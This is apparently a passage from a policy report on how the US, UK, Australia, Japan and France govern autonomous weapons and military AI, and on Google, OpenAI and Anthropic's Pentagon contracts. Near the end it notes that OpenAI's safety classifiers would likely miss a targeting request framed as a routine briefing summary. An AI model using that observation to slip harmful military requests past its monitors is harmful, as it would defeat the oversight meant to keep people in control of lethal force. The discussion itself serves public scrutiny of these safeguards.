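By the summer of 2026, the argument had moved to the definitions. In July, Just Security published an analysis that started from the premise that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. It favoured updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them. Anduril's Altius drone shows why people disagree. It can fly a whole mission alone, but its operator is supposed to make the final decision.

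Part of the trouble is that the directive defines autonomous weapons by ability and semi-autonomous weapons by purpose. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and attack targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select and attack targets on its own, but whose owner always intends an operator to select them, seems to meet both definitions. Its exemption from senior review depends on whether the military intends any of its modes to be autonomous.

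Whether a weapon is reviewed therefore depends largely on what the service declares. The directive requires purchasing guidance to make programmes document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. But the working group advises on whether a weapon needs review only when a service or agency asks, and a programme manager with a deadline has an obvious reason not to ask. The definitions also matter to some AI companies, whose contracts with the Pentagon cite the directive.

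One remedy would be to classify a weapon by everything its hardware and software can do on delivery, including functions that are switched off. The directive already forbids commanders to switch a supervised drone to a mode that selects and attacks targets on its own without approval, but under this test officials would have examined that mode in advance. The drawback is that many cheap drones may soon have some ability to pick out targets, and three senior officials cannot study each model closely. They might end up approving whole lists of models at once.

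The pressure for speed makes this more likely. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In the autumn Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also issued guidance to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons would not need the senior reviews anyway, if an operator supervises them and they defend a base or a ship.

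### The attempt to make the standard law

Each year Congress writes a defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon as Congress worked on the 2027 bill. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that would put the standard of appropriate human judgment and the directive's review process into law. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

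The wording came largely from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, the draft also includes much of a proposal by another Democrat, Mark Kelly, that aimed to keep people in authority over lethal force. Under the draft, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

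The committee's text goes further than the directive. According to the Arms Control Association, operators must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its action, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

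The records and the repository are probably the most valuable additions. The directive calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit, but an investigator looking into a strike on a lorry needs a record of what the software detected and why it classed the lorry as a tank. Reports of near misses matter because an attack that an operator stops leaves no damage to investigate, so engineers may otherwise never hear of the fault. A repository could reveal that operators in five units had each stopped the same mistake once.

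The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. States have made political pledges on this, but the draft would make the ban US law. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have barred AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the draft does not. A president could therefore receive a list of targets drawn up by AI, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

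The Arms Control Association's account gives no indication that a person would have to approve each attack. A supervisor with a working stop button could satisfy the rules on intervention, as on the warship. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Its draft also included a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. A statute that followed the directive's definitions would not settle them either. A separate 2026 bill before the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention, which is almost the directive's wording.

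The draft may also be hard to enforce. It makes the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for ensuring that these systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer people and less money for realistic testing, the office would have to rely heavily on what the services and manufacturers chose to show it.

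The bill then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, cited President Trump's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of spending, MeriTalk reported. The House meanwhile advanced its own version, which included a scheme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, promises faster progress on autonomous systems and does not mention human judgment. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to put robust limits in the final bill.

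The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appeared as a new text on 8 December 2026. It is probably the compromise between the chambers, since it provides for a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators explain what they have agreed. Its sections on procurement and research include standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. On that date, the bill still needed the votes of both chambers and the president's signature. The Senate committee's rules on human judgment will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law.

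## British rules and those of other armed forces

Britain, like the United States, permits weapons that choose their own targets and does not require a person to approve each attack. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People may either supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating parameters in advance.

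Under the British policy, a drone could spend an hour over a marked area of ten square kilometres and attack any rocket launcher of one model that it finds there, without asking anyone. The only human involvement could be choosing the area, the hour and the model of launcher. The ministry argues that constant supervision can needlessly limit a weapon, and gives the example of a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles. The argument is as good for that ship as for the American one. It is weak for the drone, which has an hour to act, although a jammed radio link might be a reason to let it work alone.

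The policy also states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK government defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under that definition, the policy rules out the drone only if someone decides that choosing an area, an hour and a target type is too little human involvement. The policy contains no test for deciding this.

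In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the government's admission that there are limits on what machines should do, but complained that the policy lacked detail. In September 2022, a parliamentarian asked what plans the government had to explain the phrase, so that officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

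### What British projects must write down

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published much more detailed rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936. They apply to everyone in the ministry and the armed forces who develops or uses AI, and they cover image recognition in surveillance and decision-support software as well as weapons. The warehouse software would therefore fall under them, though probably not under the Pentagon's directive.

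JSP 936 does not define context-appropriate involvement either, but it requires each project to state, for every agreed use, where people exercise that involvement and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the use changes, the project must review the arrangement. For the drone, the project might state that a staff officer draws the area from that morning's reconnaissance, the commander authorises the launch, and nobody intervenes afterwards. This statement protects nobody by itself, but a lawyer can object to it before the drone enters service, and an investigator can later compare it with what the staff officer did.

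Several other requirements would affect the drone's design:

- The project must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work and put limits on its behaviour, which may be limits of place, time or function.
- If the drone has more than one mode, the project must assess the effects on people in all of them. The American exemptions, by contrast, depend partly on which modes the military intends to use.
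- After an update, engineers must test old behaviour as well as new, so that a drone retrained to recognise disguised launchers still ignores farm lorries.
- In service, the forces must monitor both the drone's performance and its surroundings, at a rate that suits the context.

The rules distinguish between "must", which is compulsory, and "should", which is recommended practice. Much of what would help an officer reviewing targets is only recommended. When AI gives an operator advice, the project *should* identify other sources of information. When the advice supports an important or risky decision, an expert *should* check it further. An army could skip both for the warehouse software without breaking a compulsory rule, but it would still have to meet the general duties on law, testing and risk.

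### Who answers and who approves

Each main branch of the Ministry of Defence, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the branch has procedures for using AI safely and ethically. When a system moves from one branch to another, the receiving branch's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each branch's executive board must also send the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence.

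These officers have less technical control than their title suggests. According to *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a UK Ministry of Defence report on how the branches are applying JSP 936, they do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for using them in operations. Project leaders and local commanders manage most risks. The 2022 policy gives the person in charge of a system a useful protection, because they should not accept responsibility for it unless they are satisfied that they can exercise enough control for the risks involved.

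Approval depends on a risk rating. The project team gives each use of AI one of five ratings, based on how severe an ethical harm would be and how likely it is.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The branch concerned, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |

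The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. It therefore assumes that even the safeguards most likely to fail in war will work. Suppose the drone's team considers the danger to civilian lorries severe, then lowers the rating to moderate because fresh reconnaissance will show that the area is empty. The Army could then approve the drone itself. If units in the field launched it on reconnaissance that was six hours old, the rating would have been too low, and nobody outside the Army would have had to check it.

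JSP 936 singles out AI that contributes to physical attacks for "special attention". But whether teams must refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit depends on the same risk ratings, so a project with a low rating might avoid that check too. Outsiders cannot easily judge how teams arrive at the ratings, because Part 2 of the rules covers the method. *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of discussion cards on military AI, lists Part 2 as unavailable to the general public. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook to help developers follow the policy, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

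Under the British rules, if an AI system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the forces must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The rules do not specify who makes the decision to withdraw it during a battle.

The ministry leaves much more to judgment. The cover note to JSP 936 describes the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet meet them should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, acceptability depends on how a system works, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a given idea can be made acceptable.

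The same note bases British policy on "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer. Britain uses the phrase more loosely than they do, because it counts context-appropriate human involvement as such control, even though this involvement may end at launch.

### Australia's accountable officers

Australia's rules are shorter and put more weight on individuals. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI system at each stage of its life. When a system passes from the buyers to the users, the department must document the transfer, and the outgoing officer must explain the system's risks and limitations to the next officer. Officers can delegate authority but remain accountable.

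The Accountable Officer must also ensure that the system has an appropriate "control model", such as a human in the loop, a human on the loop or "Machine-Machine-Teaming". The policy does not match these models to kinds of weapon, and it sets no minimum level of human control for weapons that kill. The launcher-hunting drone would need legal advice at the earliest opportunity, a legal review, a named officer and a written account of its controls. That officer would decide whether anyone had to watch it during the hour.

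An article published in 2026 on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, argues that Australian commanders working with allies in practice follow whichever standard the ally has built into the software. In its scenario, software supplied by an ally proposes a target with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied intelligence staff whom the Australian commander has never met have watched the target for sixteen hours. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer, and has no procedure to follow. Britain does require the senior AI officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it.

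The article offers five draft procedures for units to try. None of them is an order.

1. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising a strike.
2. Staff flag a target if the software's training data are of unknown origin or come from an ally, or if engineers have recently updated the model. A flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what the unit must record and can trigger a later review.
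3. A second person must authorise strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm, and may also have to authorise those that an ally's software recommends.
4. The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
5. After a strike, the unit records the model, its confidence and the checks that people made, and sends the record up so that others can look for patterns.

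The last draft is probably the most useful, because it would let somebody compare approvals with results across many strikes. The fourth has the right five questions, but its thirty-second limit is too short, leaving six seconds for each question and its answer. The first could become a ritual, because a commander can repeat "point nine four" without knowing whether the score means anything. The drone makes no recommendation for anyone to question after takeoff, so the unit would have to follow these procedures before launch.

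### Japan's power to cancel a project

Japan concentrates its checks at the start, during research and development. When the defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced new rules in June 2025, he linked the ministry's interest in AI to new ways of fighting and a rapidly declining population (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). The rules, set out in the ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), sort equipment by whether the AI's output affects a function that can destroy something. If it doesn't, the project counts as low-risk and its own staff do most of the assessment.

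The drone would fail that test, so it would go to a legal and policy review before the project began. The reviewers would check the proposal against humanitarian law and against a separate rule that forbids lethal autonomous weapons operating "completely without human involvement". If they found it ineligible, the ministry would cancel the project before it had spent much money or many careers depended on the drone.

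The text does not settle whether the reviewers should use that power here. They must ask whether the design allows for an appropriate level of human judgment within a responsible chain of command, wording very close to the American standard. One reviewer could reasonably say that the commander who draws the area exercises that judgment, while another could say that nobody judges whether to attack this particular launcher, beside this house. The word "completely" supports the first reading, because almost every weapon has had some human involvement before launch.

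If the drone passed, officials with knowledge of AI would examine it again before design approval, before testing and before operation. Their checklist includes measures against excessive reliance on the AI, a problem JSP 936 treats mainly as a matter of training. The Japan Times identified objectivity as a key challenge because the ministry would be reviewing its own project, and added that the rules' effectiveness depends on how much data private companies disclose.

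The guideline also covers only research and development. It would probably not apply to a finished drone bought abroad, and it does not cover how units should use one. The ministry is under pressure to move faster. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), an official warned in September 2026 that working with American forces would be difficult if Japanese forces could not keep up with them. The ministry still wants to keep humans involved while making maximum use of AI.

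### The French line between full and partial autonomy

France's defence ethics committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) drew the clearest line among the four countries, but its opinions only advise the minister and do not bind the armed forces. Its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) divides lethal weapons with high-level autonomy into two kinds. A fully autonomous weapon (*SALA*) can change its own operating rules beyond the framework set by people, and can decide to act without a commander's assessment of the situation. The committee recommends that France not use, make or export such weapons. A partially autonomous weapon (*SALIA*) may identify and attack targets by itself, but only in tasks that a commander has assigned, under set conditions and within a limited space and time.

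The drone fits the second description almost exactly. The committee would allow it if the commander set an objective, limits of time and place, and rules of engagement for each mission. The drone would also need technical or organisational safeguards to keep it within those constraints, because the committee did not want the distinction to depend only on people using the weapon well. The committee also recommended emergency deactivation, but only "where appropriate".

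The line is clear partly because it excludes only extreme cases. Few armies would want a weapon that rewrites its own orders, so France gives up little by renouncing one. The committee put no figures on "limited", so a weapon that searched for targets across a whole province for a week might still count as partially autonomous. ActuIA reported that the French ministry condemned fully autonomous weapons in almost the same terms as the committee and promised to study the opinion before commenting on the rest.

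The 2021 opinion deliberately leaves out software that only helps people decide. The committee addressed AI more broadly in a later opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. It held that the human decision should depend on the context and remain subject to the commander's assessment, and that whoever makes it must report to a superior. It also recommended technology that lets commanders vary the degree of automation. It wanted soldiers trained to notice when an AI system is failing and to fight without it, so that people remain able to take over.

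### When the hour runs out

The differences between these texts matter more when the plan goes wrong. Suppose that after 59 minutes the drone detects two launchers 300 metres outside its area. Under the French committee's rules, the drone may not extend its own mission, and the chain of command must explicitly approve the new limits, however urgent the situation. The American directive's rule on time and area has much the same effect.

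In Britain, JSP 936 requires the project to set limits and to review again how people exercise control if the use changes. It does not specify who may move the boundary while the drone is flying, or how soon the new review must happen. In Australia, the answer would depend on the control model, and in Japan, on what the reviewers had required of the design.

A family might drive into the area after half an hour and park beside a launcher, and none of the four texts clearly requires anyone to be watching. The legal duty to cancel an attack when the danger to civilians becomes apparent is of little use if the commander receives no video. To close this gap, a government could require a live video link wherever civilians might appear and confine unwatched drones to places such as the open sea.

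NATO adopted its AI principles in 2021 and revised them in 2024. As quoted by The Cove, they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Under these principles, someone must answer for the drone's attack, but they do not specify whether that person must see it. The UK Ministry of Defence considers its own principles closely aligned with NATO's. In 2024 it reported that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which might eventually give allies a firmer basis for checking one another's software.

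### Evidence that armed forces follow the rules

Britain has published the most evidence, nearly all of it from the Ministry of Defence. The main outside examination was a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, which advised the government to "proceed with caution". The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* cites the government's ethical principles and its discussions with technologists, ethicists, lawyers and civil society. The government insisted that its approach was already cautious, while critics thought the reply merely confirmed a course it had already chosen, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. The inquiry came before JSP 936, so it could not examine whether anyone follows those rules.

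An ethics panel of outside experts and officials also advises the ministry. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record briefings by the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency on how they were putting the coming rules into practice. The panel includes critics, and a founder of Article 36 was a member when the 2022 policy on autonomous weapons appeared. But the panel has no decision-making power, and the ministry did not involve it in writing that policy.

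The October 2025 report is the best evidence on JSP 936. Seventeen organisations had appointed senior AI officers, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but the UK Ministry of Defence described its progress as at a "formative stage". Every organisation reported needing more qualified people, and the ministry was still working out how to turn general policy into guidance for particular uses. These findings come from the organisations' own statements. The report does not give the number of systems in each risk category or describe any weapon changed, delayed or refused because of the rules.

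Australia, Japan and France have published less about how their rules work in practice. Australia's policy lists parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and an inspector-general for the intelligence agencies as outside overseers. The inspector-general carried out a preliminary inquiry into those agencies' use of AI in 2024, two years before the policy appeared. There seems to be no public assessment of whether Australian units follow the new policy, no published result of a Japanese review, and no French account of a weapon found unacceptable under the committee's criteria.

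Secrecy explains some of this, since a detailed account of the drone's limits would help an enemy avoid it, but it does not explain the missing totals. The British ministry could publish how many weapons projects received each risk rating, how many went to ministers and how many it stopped, without revealing anything about a particular drone.

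## Company principles and contracts with the Pentagon

In June 2018 Google published *AI Principles*, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technology whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Thousands of employees had just protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's software to analyse drone video, and the company had decided not to renew the contract. Under the American, British and Japanese rules, the ministry that wants a weapon does most of the checking, whereas Google was an outside supplier that could refuse to sell.

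The list had gaps. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The ban also did not clearly cover general-purpose language models, because injuring people is not their main purpose, even if an army uses one to sort intelligence about targets. But any employee could compare a proposed contract with the list and object.

Google removed the list in February 2025. In the new text, it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its AI with user goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In a post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

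The new text replaces instructions on what employees should turn down with instructions to take care with what they accept. It does not define oversight, due diligence or feedback. It also puts "user goals" first, which may cause difficulty when the user is an army at war.

### What Google's three promises would involve

The usual standard for companies is the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these non-binding principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses and try to prevent harm that customers do with their products. In armed conflict, they should also respect humanitarian law. An army might, for example, use a Google model to summarise intercepted phone calls and include one summary in the target entry for the warehouse.

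The Guiding Principles do not mention human oversight of AI, but for Google it would be one of the measures a company takes after identifying a risk. Google would ask who reads the summaries, whether that person can listen to the original call, how many summaries they handle in an hour and what happens if they object. It could then write minimum conditions into the contract and design the software to show the recording next to the summary. A contract that only required "appropriate" oversight would leave all of this to the army.

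Due diligence has four parts: assessing actual and possible harm, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked, and telling people about it. Before signing, Google would test how often the model mistakes a joke or local slang for a threat. It should also consult people who might be affected. Google would struggle to interview residents of a town that an army may bomb, but the Guiding Principles allow it to consult independent experts and human rights groups instead. If the army misused the summaries, Google should use whatever influence it had to stop the misuse, and consider ending the relationship if that failed. Tracking is the hardest part, because Google would need to know what the army was doing with the model.

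A feedback mechanism could be a button for reporting a bad summary, but the Guiding Principles call for much more. People harmed by a company's activities should have an accessible way to complain, and the company should help put things right if it caused or contributed to the harm. However, a family whose home was next to the warehouse would probably never learn that a Google model had summarised a phone call. The army would therefore have to start the process by telling Google whenever an inquiry traced a mistake to the model.

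Google has published general reports on how it manages AI risks. In 2019 it released a summary of an outside human rights assessment of a tool that recognises celebrities in pictures. There appears to be no public assessment of its work for the Pentagon.

Much of what the public knows about that work comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. Google agreed in 2025 to advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on adversaries' AI techniques and lead seminars on "responsible AI". The AI companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The Google documents released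 by September 2026 contained no section on oversight, but the government had not yet produced the company's agreement for classified networks.

### What OpenAI's contract forbids

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The 2026 agreements went further by allowing the companies' models onto the classified networks where the armed forces handle intelligence and plan operations. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026 and published some of the clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

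OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's system "for all lawful purposes". It forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where the law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". It also bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under those rules. OpenAI's publicly stated red line, which has no such condition, is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

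The condition matters because American rules require little human involvement. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets a commander exercise judgment before launch, so a loitering munition that then chose which tanks to attack might already fall outside OpenAI's ban. Government lawyers could also argue that the directive requires judgment rather than control.

The ban could also shrink if the Pentagon rewrote the directive. Suppose a new version did not require human control for weapons attacking vehicles in a combat zone. On an ordinary reading, OpenAI's contract would permit that use as soon as the new version took effect, without renegotiation.

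OpenAI disagrees, saying that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today" and that the current standards therefore apply even if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law in force when the contract was signed.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording of OpenAI's Pentagon contract does not freeze the law as it stood at signing. American courts normally take "applicable law" to mean the law at the time someone acts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts that required them to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. Congress then changed the rules, and the Supreme Court held that the clause had not frozen the old ones. Lawyers who want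 to freeze the law include an explicit clause, and OpenAI has published no such clause.

Some of these precedents show only that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, which is less than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. The Pentagon can still promise a supplier not to do something legal, as it did when it accepted Anthropic's earlier terms. OpenAI's weapons clause is weak because of how it is drafted. Its only dated reference is to the 2023 directive, in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control has no date. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, points out that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants.

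The clauses on surveillance are firmer, partly because OpenAI went back to improve them. The first version prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Purchased data had been a gap in the contract, because location data is on sale and an agency that buys it may not need a warrant. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency cannot use the system without a further modification of the contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so an analyst who searches for a foreign suspect and collects thousands of Americans' messages along the way may not violate it.

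### Cloud, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI's better reply to its critics relies on three practical safeguards, not on the wording. The company says that the models run only in the cloud, that it operates its own safety systems, and that its security-cleared staff take part.

A cloud-only model runs in a data centre and is never installed on a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud-only limit is a real obstacle to such weapons, because a drone loses its connection to the data centre when an enemy jams its radio, and a weapon with two seconds to act cannot wait for an answer. But a drone with a good connection could still send pictures to the cloud and receive instructions. More importantly, a decision-support system does not need anything on the drone. A cloud model could help mark the warehouse as a target, and the contract would allow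 it as long as a person made whatever decisions the rules reserve for people.

The safety systems include classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for forbidden content. OpenAI says classifiers let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier might well flag a request to choose a target and launch a missile. It would be less likely to flag a request to summarise 200 phone calls for an air strike, because the request looks much the same as one for a briefing. A classifier also cannot observe what happens after the answer reaches the officer's screen, which determines whether a person really made the decision.

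OpenAI describes its cleared staff as "in the loop", but it does not claim that they approve each use. According to The Intercept, the February contract allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, and to help government employees use the system. These engineers might notice misuse early, but they would have to report on the people they were sent to help. The contract's "System Oversight" section might explain who checks what, but the government redacted all of it.

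The released documents also suggest that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one version of the contract described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says this version was a Pentagon draft and that the company rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. The February agreement has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted the text there too. OpenAI may well be right about the draft, but outsiders still cannot find out how often the military's version of the models refuses requests, or which requests it refuses.

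### What Google reportedly agreed to

Google and xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" on the Pentagon's unclassified platform and removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI supplied ChatGPT with its standard guardrails, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

In the spring of 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The company has not published the contract, so the details come from press reports. The agreement reportedly says the system "should not be used" for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over what the government does with it. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which cites The Information. OpenAI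 kept full discretion over its own safety settings.

The word "should" matters because in contracts "shall" usually creates a duty, while "should" often only expresses an expectation. Britain's rules on military AI draw the same distinction between what projects must and should do. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that his employer was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". OpenAI's ban is probably binding but applies only where the Pentagon's own rules require human control. Google's ban does not depend on those rules, but the Pentagon may be free to ignore it.

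A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The phrase echoes the 2025 principles, and Google has not explained what it means in either place. Google could reasonably reply that the armed forces know more than a software company about overseeing weapons. But if it relies on their judgment, its promise of human oversight gives the public nothing beyond the Pentagon's own procedures, and the company has no means of checking whether those procedures work.

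Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule", which would give operators of AI weapons a few seconds to think before an attack. An operator might notice a bus on the screen in that time, but could not check why the software marked the warehouse. Even the officer with nearly five minutes per target could not do that.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the same terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance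 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, while those prohibitions were in force.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memo that required "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. The memo presented the requirement as a clarification of what responsible AI means, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

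Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. The concern about reliability is an engineering claim that tests could confirm or refute, and a better model might resolve it. A more capable model would worsen the surveillance problem, which is mostly about the law.

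Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

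Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

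### The case against letting a supplier set limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the law, not a software company, decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael raised the practical concern that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

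Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

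Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that military operations face uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Khlaaf, for example, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make wartime decisions that are a state's responsibility.

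The argument is convincing against a company that wants to approve missions, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the proposed phone call would have slowed operations without adding much of a check, because the person answering would know far less about the target than the officer calling.

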